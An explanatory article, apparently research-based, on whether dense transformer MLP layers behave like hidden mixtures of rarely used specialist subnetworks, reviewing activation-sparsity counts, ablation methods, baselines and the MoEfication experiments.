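# Whether dense neural networks are implicitly mixtures of rarely used specialist subnetworks

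## What the claim says and what would test it

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its list by weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and passes on the result. In a dense network, every weight is used for every input. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, which picks only a few experts to process each token (a word or a fragment of a word).

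Some researchers suspect that dense networks differ less from mixture-of-experts networks than their designs suggest. A dense network carries out all its multiplications on every input, but most of the results may be close to zero, and the ones that matter may change from input to input. The mixture claim is stronger: a trained dense network consists of specialist parts, each used only on some inputs, and some of them rarely. Nobody designed or labelled such parts, so researchers have to look for them. Whether the claim is true matters to anyone who audits a language model for rare dangerous behaviour, because a part that activates once in a million inputs can remain inactive throughout a round of testing.

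### The dense layer and the MoE layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately and holds most of the block's weights. Many papers call the MLP a feed-forward network (FFN).

An MLP layer consists of neurons. Neuron *i* has a list of incoming weights, $k_i$, and a list of outgoing weights, $v_i$. It measures how well the token's current vector $x$ matches $k_i$, passes the match through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, and adds $v_i$, scaled by the result, to the layer's output. With the common function ReLU, $\sigma(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron with a negative match adds nothing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*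 (2025) writes the layer out as a sum over its neurons, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma(x\cdot k_i+b_i)\,v_i+c$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons, typically four times the length of $x$, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. The names "key" for $k_i$ and "value" for $v_i$ go back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats the layer as a memory: the key detects a pattern and the value is what the neuron writes when the pattern turns up. A model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons makes 30,000 such small additions for each token, and *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) notes that only a few of them carry a high weight.

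An MoE layer replaces the single MLP with $n$ smaller ones, $E_1$ to $E_n$, and adds a router. The router holds one list of weights $r_j$ per expert. In the standard form, as Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, set it out, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{j\in T(x)}p_j(x)\,E_j(x),\qquad p_j(x)=\frac{\exp(r_j\cdot x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(r_m\cdot x)}$$

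where $T(x)$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest $p_j$. Suppose there are four experts, $k$ is 2, and the router's raw scores for some token are 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The formula turns these into shares of about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The layer runs the two experts with the highest shares, adds their outputs with weights 0.64 and 0.23, and never computes the others.

Engineers build mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers to save computation. *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014) observes that in ordinary deep networks, computation grows with the number of parameters (learned values, mostly weights), because each example uses every parameter, usually in one multiplication and one addition. An MoE can have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

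Because the order of a sum makes no difference, any MLP layer can be written exactly as a sum of experts by dividing its neurons into groups, calling each group an expert, and setting every gate to one. This works for any grouping, even in a layer with random weights, so the similarity between the two formulas is not evidence for the mixture claim. The claim is substantive only if it means that most groups add almost nothing on a given input, so that leaving them out would hardly change the output.

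An expert can also be as small as a single neuron. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the neurons inside an expert as "tiny" experts, because part of each neuron's incoming weights determines whether it activates, much as the router determines which expert runs. Taken literally, this makes every ReLU layer a mixture of $d$ experts, and the only remaining question is how many activate. A claim about specialist *subnetworks* also requires that the neurons form groups.

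### Where the idea came from

Mixtures of experts began as a way to reduce interference between subtasks. A single network that trains on different subtasks on different occasions tends to learn slowly and generalise badly, because weight changes that help it with one subtask make it worse at another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed using several expert networks and a gating network that selects which experts handle each case. An error on a case then changes the weights of the experts selected for it, but not those of the other experts.

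Jacobs and colleagues got the experts to specialise by changing the error function. Earlier systems compared the right answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert was trained to correct the error left by the others, and the system tended to use many experts for every case. The new function compared each expert's output with the whole answer and weighted the resulting error by the gate's probability of choosing that expert, which made the experts compete. Jacobs and colleagues tested a refined version on measurements of four vowels from 75 speakers. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, and in every run two or three of the four or eight experts ended up doing almost all the work.

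That detail is awkward for the mixture claim. An ordinary MLP layer *is* a blend: its neurons' outputs add up, and training adjusts each neuron to reduce the error that the rest leave behind. By the reasoning of 1991, a dense network should drift towards many neurons cooperating on everything, and specialists, if they turn up anyway, need an explanation. (The reasoning comes from very small systems, so it shifts the burden of proof and no more.)

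Yoshua Bengio wanted much larger networks that needed only a manageable amount of computation. Dropout, then a new training method, switches off units at random. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) proposed switching them off "in a learned and optimized way", which he called conditional computation. He modeled this on decision trees, where each answer rules out whole branches, which the computer then skips. But he wanted the gating units to form overlapping patterns rather than a tree's exclusive branches, so that the network could combine its parts freely. He also noted that some parameters would be "used very rarely, requiring more data to estimate", a problem that applies directly to rare specialists.

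Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made mixtures of experts work at scale, with up to thousands of experts in a layer and a top-$k$ router. In one of their language models, each input used 4 of 4,096 experts, so if inputs were spread evenly, each expert would process about one in a thousand. But the router tended to choose the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often, so the researchers added a penalty to spread the load. Transformers with expert layers in place of MLP layers followed from 2020 on.

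In all this work, the experts were there by design. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, instead converted finished dense transformers into MoE models and concluded that the MLP layers "are naturally mixtures of experts". Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, later proposed the testable hypothesis that a sparsely activating MoE layer can approximate the dense MLP layers of a pretrained transformer well. This hypothesis concerns only how closely one function can approximate another. It does not say that each expert does a recognisable job or that any of them is rarely used.

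### Four conditions

The mixture claim is better taken as four conditions, each of which can hold while the next one fails.

*Sparse use* means that only a small part of the network matters on any one input, and that which part matters depends on the input. A network that survives heavy pruning, the deletion of weights or neurons that contribute little, is sparse only in a fixed way, because the deleted parts are the same for every input. What remains is a smaller dense network with no specialists in it. (Lottery tickets, small subnetworks that can train from their original starting weights about as well as the whole, are also sparse in this fixed way.) The mixture claim requires sparsity that depends on the input. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) illustrates this with a picture that seems to show a car, for which the network need only compute its vehicle-detecting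 units. One way to distinguish the two kinds of sparsity is to collect the neurons that matter on one input, then on two, then on a thousand. The collection stops growing almost at once if the sparsity is fixed, but keeps growing until it includes most of the layer if the sparsity depends on the input.

*Stable grouping* means that the parts that matter fall into groups that are repeatedly used together. Sparse use does not guarantee this, because each input could use its own combination of neurons, the way each word uses its own combination of letters. Bengio's overlapping gates would have worked much like that.

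*Separable function* means that removing a group harms one function and spares the others. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) objects that earlier work defined modules by activity statistics or by clustering the connections, which leaves it unclear whether the modules correspond to anything the network does. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studied networks built from modules and found that only extreme separation of the wiring led to separation of function. A visible cluster is therefore only a candidate for a functional module. Separation also comes in degrees. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only part of a system and "modularity" when that specialisation is very pronounced, but it gives no exact cut-off.

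*Rare use* means that some groups matter on only a tiny share of inputs. A network could divide neatly into a part for grammar and a part for meaning, both used on at least half of all sentences, and have no rarely used part. Rare use is the hardest condition to check by observation, because a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of missing a kind of input that occurs once in 100,000.

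### Six neurons and a hundred inputs

In a hypothetical example, a layer with six neurons processes 100 inputs: 49 pieces of ordinary prose, 49 pieces of computer code, and 2 unusual inputs, such as chess games in notation. Exactly two neurons fire on each input, and the network gets that input wrong if either of those neurons is missing. The table shows two possible firing patterns.

| Neurons that fire | Separate pattern | Mixed pattern |
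|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 49 prose | 17 prose, 16 code, 1 chess |
| 3 and 4 | 49 code | 16 prose, 17 code |
| 5 and 6 | 2 chess | 16 prose, 16 code, 1 chess |

The separate pattern meets all four conditions. Two of the six neurons fire on each input, and the pair varies with the input. The same pairs recur. Switching off neurons 5 and 6 ruins both chess games and nothing else, and switching off neurons 1 and 2 ruins the prose but not the code or the chess. Neurons 5 and 6 matter on 2 percent of inputs.

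The mixed pattern is just as sparse, and its pairs are just as stable, perhaps because they respond to the length of the line. But switching off neurons 5 and 6 now disrupts a third of the prose, a third of the code and one chess game, and switching off either of the other pairs does similar damage. None of the pairs specializes in any of the listed functions, and none is rarely used. Counting active neurons gives two out of six in both patterns, and clustering neurons by which ones fire together gives the same three pairs in both.

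Small changes to the example give the other cases. If neurons 1 and 2 fire on all 100 inputs, the layer is sparse in the fixed way, and deleting the other four doesn't change the output on those inputs. If all fifteen possible pairs fire on different inputs, use is sparse but the grouping isn't stable. If the three pairs serve three equally common kinds of text, every part of the claim holds except rare use. Now suppose we start from the separate pattern, but chess games fire neurons 2 and 3, one of which is also used for prose and the other for code. This case should worry an auditor, because the rare ability has no neurons of its own and nobody can remove it without damaging the common ones.

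The separate pattern also shows why average scores reveal little about rarely used parts. Without neurons 5 and 6, the network still gets 98 of 100 inputs right.

### Parts, and ways of removing them

The remaining terms are for describing real networks, where inputs are not labelled and neurons are not cleanly on or off.

Ablation, which neuroscientists call a lesion, means switching off part of a network to see what its output loses. The usual ways are to set the part's activity to zero or to its average value, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing what goes on inside language models. The survey also explains why activity alone is weak evidence. A later layer may cancel a strong signal, so the output may not need a very active part, and the parts behind a behaviour stay dormant if the test data never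 bring it out.

A double dissociation is a pair of ablations in which removing part A harms only function A and removing part B harms only function B. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case, in which injury to Broca's area impairs speaking and injury to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. A single ablation is weaker evidence, because the function it harms might be the more fragile one and suffer from damage anywhere. Even a double dissociation is not conclusive, since *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which distributed networks without separate modules also produced them.

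A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activity, which need not line up with single neurons. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on their difference. Removing either neuron harms both functions, but removing the "sum" direction harms only the first. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, therefore distinguish three levels at which a network may be modular. At the strictest level, sorting the neurons into sets is enough to separate the functions. The next level requires a rotation of the whole space, and the loosest requires a more general linear change of coordinates. To ablate a subspace, they change coordinates, set the chosen coordinates to zero and change back. A network may still have specialist subspaces even if a search for specialist neurons fails. However, the looser levels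 give the search more ways to find a separation by chance.

In superposition, a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a small example in which five features fit into two dimensions by pointing at the corners of a pentagon. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but this is tolerable as long as they seldom occur together. The paper hypothesizes that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, features may be used sparsely even if neurons are not, and the neurons that represent a rare feature will usually have other functions too. Saha and colleagues caution that superposition describes how features share space but doesn't settle whether one computation can be disrupted while another is spared.

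A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network used to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of features, which often has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the original vector. It is trained to rebuild the original activity accurately while keeping the active entries few and small. Zhang and colleagues note that broad, frequent features can crowd out specific, infrequent ones. An SAE may thus miss the rare features that an auditor is looking for. SAEs find patterns in activity, but they don't show whether a separate piece of the network's weights corresponds to each pattern.

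### Why every measurement needs a control

Almost any network looks somewhat specialised if the search is thorough enough. A layer has thousands of neurons, and some will by chance respond more to code than to prose. A clustering program set to produce ten clusters will return ten even if the neurons don't form distinct groups. So each of the four conditions needs a comparison with a baseline that has no learned specialists.

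The easiest comparison is with random groupings. The researcher randomly divides the same neurons into groups of the same sizes and repeats the test. With six neurons, there are only fifteen ways to form three pairs, so a random grouping has a one in fifteen chance of being right, which is too high to rule out luck. In ablation studies, the equivalent control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons, since removing any neurons does some harm.

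The random baseline for such a test needs to be chosen carefully. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons specialised by subject matter inside mixture-of-experts models. For each subject, they listed the top few percent of neurons on each half of the texts and measured the overlap between the two lists. Two random lists that each take 6.25 percent of the neurons would share about 6.25 percent of their members. But that baseline favours the hypothesis too much, because lists that draw mostly on the same few experts will overlap more than that even when the choice within each expert is random. If each list includes 50 neurons from the same expert of 100, chance alone gives 25 in common on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore also computed the overlap expected when each expert keeps its number of chosen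 neurons and only the choice within it is random.

To test a claim about wiring, a researcher can randomly shuffle the trained weights within a layer and look for clusters again. If the clusters are just as clean, they reflected the mix of large and small weights, not which neurons connect to which.

In an untrained network, random weights push a ReLU neuron above zero about as often as below, so roughly half the neurons fire on a given input, the figure Zhang, Lin and colleagues give for a randomly initialised model. Which neurons fire changes with the input. A changing set of active neurons is therefore not evidence of learning by itself. A study that reports one also has to show either that the set is much smaller than half the neurons or that its members belong together in a way that the active neurons in an untrained network do not.

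The test also needs a control for the inputs. Boix-Adsera compares a layer's behaviour on activations from real text with its behaviour on random vectors that have the same mean and correlations. If an MoE layer can imitate the dense layer with as few active parameters on noise as on text, its success reflects the flexibility of MoE layers. If it can do so only on text, part of the structure lies in the inputs from earlier layers, and the dense layer's own weights may explain less of the result.

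## Counting which neurons are active

The simplest test of the mixture claim is to count how many neurons fire on each token. This is easy in a ReLU network, because a neuron that doesn't fire outputs exactly zero. The count shows whether each token uses only a small share of the neurons. Counting how often each neuron fires over many tokens shows how rarely individual neurons are used.

### Few neurons fire, and not always the same ones

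Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted active neurons in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, and much later work starts from their count. They trained T5-Base, a language model, and ViT-B/16, an image classifier, both with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. On an average token (for the classifier, an image patch), 3.0 percent of neurons fired in T5-Base, or about 92 per layer, and 6.3 percent fired in ViT-B/16. At the start of training, around 50 percent fired in both models, and nothing in the training objective rewarded inactivity. T5's figures were almost the same on text it had not trained on.

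Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, fewer than 1 percent of neurons fired in many of the middle layers. Widening the layers lowered the percentage but raised the number of neurons that fired.

The average could also be low because the same 3 percent of neurons are always on and the rest never are. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a pretrained T5-Base and recorded how often each neuron in the first MLP layer fired. A few fired on about half of the tokens, 93.5 percent fired on fewer than one token in ten, and every neuron fired at least once. The active set therefore changes with the input. However, few neurons in this layer were rarely used. About 99 percent fired on more than 1 percent of tokens, which leaves some 30 neurons below that. The least active one fired on about 0.001 percent, or roughly four tokens.

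*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) measures how the share of neurons that have fired at least once grows as more tokens are processed. Its main model is a six-layer transformer with 32,768 neurons per MLP layer. In the last layer, 3.0 percent of neurons fired on an average token, 58 percent fired at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and 95.6 percent fired at least once in a batch of 8,192, as expected if sparsity depends on the input. In the first layer the shares were 4.1, 12.2 and 13.3 percent. The batch added few neurons that a single sequence had not already used, so this layer's sparsity is close to fixed, with largely the same neurons active across inputs. A tenth of the neurons that the first layer used in a sequence fired on at least 94 percent of the sequence's tokens.

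Most of the first layer's other neurons stopped firing during training, whereas Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in T5. Sample size can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues used fifty times as many tokens, but nearly all of T5's first-layer neurons fire often enough to be detected within 8,192 tokens. The models differ in design and width, and Wild and Anderson found that wider layers have a larger share of unused neurons.

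A silent neuron may be dead or just rarely active. At step 50,000 of a million-step run, Wild and Anderson took one batch, fixed every neuron that was silent on it at zero, and continued training. This removed about 30 percent of the neurons, yet accuracy was no different from an ordinary run. Removing the same fraction at random made performance collapse. The silent neurons evidently didn't matter for average accuracy, but some could still have been specialists for inputs too rare to appear in that one batch.

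### Sparse firing with nothing to specialise in

One possible explanation for these figures is a division of labour, in which each neuron responds to a few of the many subjects in natural text and images. Li and colleagues tested explanations of this kind with three experiments on the image classifier.

The first experiment tested whether sparsity comes from the order that labels impose on the images. It replaced 50, 70 or 100 percent of the labels in ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, with random ones. If the labels' order caused sparsity, firing should have become dense. Instead, it became sparser with up to 70 percent random labels. With all labels random, the shallow layers were sparser than usual and the deep layers denser, but fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer fired.

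In the second experiment, each image consisted of independent random pixel values, so it had no edges, textures or objects to detect. Again the first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, and every layer stayed under 10 percent active.

A network can memorise noise, though, and a memory for individual images might itself consist of specialist neurons. The third experiment rules out this explanation. Li and colleagues generated fresh random images with random labels throughout training, so the network was never shown the same pair twice. They ran it to test whether sparsity comes from having more capacity than the data require, since no network has spare capacity when the data are unlimited. The first four layers were again sparser than normal. The middle layers were considerably denser, with about 10 to 20 percent of their neurons firing, but that is still far below the 50 percent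 that fire in an untrained network.

The third result undermines any inference from sparse firing to specialist subnetworks. The images in that data carry no information about their labels, so there are no separate functions for neurons to specialize in, yet at least four-fifths of the neurons in those middle layers are inactive on a typical input. An untrained network is therefore too lenient a baseline for these counts, and a network trained on noise is fairer. Compared with that network, the normal classifier's 6.3 percent is unremarkable. All three experiments used images, so they don't provide a matching baseline for language.

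In a network trained on real text, which neurons fire may well depend on the subject. A low count of active neurons isn't evidence that it does, but none of this is evidence against specialists either.

### Why training silences neurons

Li and colleagues concluded that the likelier source of sparsity is the training process itself, and they proved a result about its first step. Suppose the network's output is $\sum_i \sigma(p_i)\,v_i$, where $p_i$ is how well the input matches neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the neuron's list of outgoing weights, still random and zero on average. Let the loss $\ell$ be half the squared distance between this output and a target $y$. For a ReLU neuron that is firing, the slope of the loss is

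$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}=\sigma(p_i)\,\lVert v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(p_j)\,v_i\cdot v_j-v_i\cdot y$$

The second and third terms average to zero over the random weights, because $v_i$ is as likely to point away from the other neurons' weights and from the target as towards them. The first term is positive, so lowering $p_i$ lowers the loss on average, and the first training step pushes firing neurons towards inactivity. Intuitively, a neuron with random outgoing weights adds noise to the output, and making it less active reduces that noise. Li and colleagues proved the same for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use.

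The proof covers only the last layer and the first training step, because after that step the outgoing weights depend on the targets. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers all layers and long training runs. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights at which small changes hardly raise the loss, and training with noisy gradients tends to end up in one. Inactive ReLU neurons contribute to flatness because a small change to their weights usually leaves their output at zero. Peng and colleagues derived an equation in which the share of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by the product of the squared size of the layer's inputs and the squared size of the gradients at its neurons. They observed that the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training, so the share fell.

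That last step was measured rather than derived, so the account links sparsity to flatness without fully explaining why the ratio falls. Their interventions do support the account, since architectural changes designed to lower the ratio improved sparsity at inference by at least 36 percent relative to ordinary transformers. Neither account involves subjects, skills or rare inputs.

### Models whose neurons never quite switch off

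Most current language models don't use ReLU. Their MLP layers are gated: each neuron has two lists of incoming weights, $u_i$ and $g_i$, and its activation (the number that scales its outgoing weights) is $(x\cdot u_i)\,\sigma(x\cdot g_i)$. The function $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, such as SiLU, which turns −2 into about −0.24 where ReLU would give zero. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the natural sparsity of older transformers is "largely absent" from such models. Researchers therefore ask how many of the smallest activations they can set to zero before the model gets worse. This question is also better for testing the mixture claim, because it concerns which neurons matter and not only which are active.

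*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies a simple rule called top-p to 13 models from three families. For each token and layer, the rule keeps the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction *p* of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has eight neurons with activations 4, −3, 1.5, 0.6, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, whose absolute values sum to 10. If *p* is 0.8, the absolute values kept must sum to at least 8. The two largest sum to 7 and the three largest to 8.5, so the rule keeps three neurons and sets five to zero, a sparsity of 62.5 percent. If *p* is 0.9, it keeps a fourth neuron and sparsity drops to 50 percent. If all eight activations were equal in size, the rule would keep seven of them at *p* = 0.8.

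Szatkowski and colleagues used the same *p* in every layer, tried a range of values and measured average accuracy on nine standard tests. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99 percent of its original accuracy. The table shows their rounded results for the neurons' activations and, calculated from them, the number of neurons per layer that the pretrained model keeps at critical sparsity.

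| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Neurons kept per layer | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,200 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,700 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 4,600 | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 50% | 4,100 | 58% |
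| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 2,600 | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50% | 4,400 | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71% | 3,200 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61% | 7,400 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13,824 | 72% | 3,900 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 9,500 | 69% |

In Gemma and Llama, critical sparsity rises with model size. The number of neurons kept also rises in Gemma, as it does in the wider versions of T5, because the layers grow faster than the share kept shrinks. The trend is less consistent in Qwen, where the 3B model tolerates more zeros than the 7B, and the 14B more than the 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this may be because depth and width don't increase together in the Qwen family. For example, the 7B model has fewer but much wider layers than the 3B. Instruction tuning, further training to follow requests, raised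 critical sparsity by ten points in Gemma 3 27B and lowered it by eleven in Qwen 2.5 3B.

These percentages are well below T5's 97 percent, but the two measures aren't comparable. T5's figure counts exact zeros, while these depend on how much loss is tolerated and on using a single cut-off rule for all layers. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound.

Critical sparsity also varies by task. Models tend to tolerate more zeros on tests where they score well, but the relationship is loose. LLaDA-8B is a language model that repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by token. Its critical sparsity is 83 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A cut-off that is harmless on one test can therefore remove neurons that the model needs for another.

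### What the 2026 counts add

Recent work makes it doubtful that gated neurons have an "on" state. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only the 30 percent of neurons with the largest activations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3 percent in most of the models they tested. But the activations they plotted had a sharp peak at zero and tapered off smoothly on both sides, with no gap between active and inactive, so the number of "active" neurons depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

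Some recent models still produce many exact zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7 percent of MLP activations were exactly zero, over about a million tokens, in Nemotron-H 8B, an NVIDIA model that squares the output of ReLU. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a gated 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU, in which an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, or 16 percent. When they added a mild penalty on the size of the activations, the average fell below 30 neurons, while accuracy on seven tests fell only from 46.4 to 46.2 percent. The Spark Transformer of You and colleagues keeps only the top-scoring 8 percent of neurons active and performs about as well as the Gemma 2 model it is based on. A model's sparsity therefore depends heavily on its developers' choices.

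The number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. In the penalised model, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the average. Fragments of web links such as "doi", which precede predictable text, activated the fewest. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, as did the first tokens of a text, which have little or no context before them.

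In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) zeroed the smallest activations inside the experts of six MoE models. The highest sparsity at which a model kept 95 percent of its accuracy ranged from 26.5 percent in a 1-billion-parameter model to 89.3 percent in a 397-billion-parameter model. This is a looser standard than critical sparsity. So even an expert that engineers built as a unit uses only some of its neurons on each token.

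In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, zeroing 95 percent of the activations in the routed experts lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, only from 61.5 to 59.8 percent. On GSM8K, a set of math problems that require long written solutions, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 76.0 percent. The 5 percent of tokens where predictions diverged most from the full model's accounted for 55 percent of the total divergence. Park and colleagues then trained a small predictor to set the cut-off separately for each token and expert, which brought GSM8K accuracy back up to 89.8 percent with about 93 percent of activations still at zero.

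Neurons that look dispensable on average can therefore be essential on a few tokens, and removing them may not lower a multiple-choice score. This is the strongest evidence of rare use that counting provides. But a difficult token may need more of the ordinary neurons rather than neurons of its own.

### Equal counts from different networks

A layer can use few neurons per token without having stable groups of neurons, and counting how often each neuron fires can't show whether such groups exist. Suppose 96 of a layer's 3,072 neurons fire on each token, which is about the level in T5. Those 96 could be one of 32 fixed groups or a new combination each time. In both cases, if all the neurons are used equally often, each one fires on 3.1 percent of tokens.

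If each token in Wild and Anderson's last layer activated a random 3 percent of neurons, practically every neuron would fire at least once in 512 tokens, but only 58 percent did. Tokens from the same text may share neurons, and rarely active neurons would also add to the shortfall. A neuron that fires on one token in 2,000 is silent in about three-quarters of 512-token sequences, regardless of which other neurons fire. Distinguishing these explanations requires recording which neurons fire together, which is also the first step in sorting them into experts.

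It is even harder to determine what neurons do by counting which ones are active. A neuron that fires on 1 percent of tokens might serve a single rare skill, or it might respond to semicolons in every kind of text. Top-p removes the weakest neurons on each token, and this set changes from token to token, so it shows only that weak contributions can be removed. Testing function requires an ablation that removes the same set of neurons on every input.

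## Rebuilding a dense layer out of experts

One way to test whether the same neurons keep working together is to sort a layer's neurons into fixed groups, let each token use only a few groups, and measure how much worse the model gets. If neurons that work together are in the same groups, performance should drop only slightly, and clearly less than with random groups of the same size.

### From neurons to experts

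Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran this test in *MoEfication* on T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a single language task. They kept the trained weights and changed only which neurons run on each input.

They began by recording which neurons fire together on the task's training examples. If $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, the co-activation value of neurons $n$ and $m$ is

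$$\text{co-activation}(n,m)=\sum_{x:\,h_n(x)>0,\;h_m(x)>0}h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

Suppose that on three inputs neuron A has activations 2, 1 and 0, neuron B has 3, 2 and 0, and neuron C has 0, 1 and 4. The value for A and B is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. It is 1 for A and C and 2 for B and C, so A and B belong in the same expert.

These values define a graph in which each neuron is a node and the co-activation value of two neurons is the strength of the link between them. A standard partitioning program divides the graph into groups of equal size while keeping the total strength of the links between groups as low as possible. It merges strongly linked neurons into "super neurons", repeatedly splits the graph in two, and then swaps neurons between groups wherever a swap lowers that total. Each group of 32 neurons becomes an expert, so a 4,096-neuron layer of T5-Large becomes 128 experts. The size is a compromise,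 because smaller experts require more routing and larger ones contain more idle neurons.

The layer also needs a router. Ideally, the router would score each expert by summing its neurons' positive activations on the input, but that requires running the whole layer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore trained a small two-layer network for each MLP layer to predict the scores, using nearly 500,000 input vectors. The converted layer runs the experts with the highest predicted scores and adds up their outputs.

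This method kept over 95 percent of the original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of the MLP weights. The largest T5 kept nearly 98 percent with a tenth of its neurons on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest T5 needed 30 to 40 percent of its neurons to do as well. On SST-2, permanently deleting T5-Large's smallest weights hurt performance far more than choosing experts for each input, so the weights the model needs vary with the input.

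### The margin over random groups

These percentages are weaker evidence for the mixture claim than they seem, because random groups of neurons do almost as well. The table shows T5-Large's accuracy when each input uses 20 percent of the neurons, or about 26 of the 128 experts. RACE is a reading comprehension test.

| Groups | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
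| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Learned | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | Learned | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | One neuron | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Co-activation | One neuron | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

The ideal router uses the true sums of activations. With it, co-activation groups beat random ones by only 0.4 to 1.8 points.

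A random split can perform acceptably with a budget of 20 percent because that is eight times what the average input uses. After fine-tuning on SST-2, T5-Large activates 2.5 percent of its neurons on an average input, or about 100 per layer. If these 100 are spread at random over 128 experts, most experts contain one or none, but the fullest 26, about 20 percent of the experts, contain nearly 60. The router adds up activations, so it also favours the experts with the most strongly activated neurons.

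The learned router widens the margin to between 1.3 and 4.0 points, presumably because 32 neurons that fire together are easier to predict than 32 unrelated ones. The one-neuron router represents each expert by the incoming weights of one of its neurons, chosen at random, and picks the experts whose representatives best match the input. Its accuracy on MNLI is 68.5 percent with co-activation groups but falls to 36.3 percent with random groups, close to guessing among three answers. This 32-point gap is the paper's best evidence of stable grouping, because it means that one neuron's activity helps to predict that of the others in its group.

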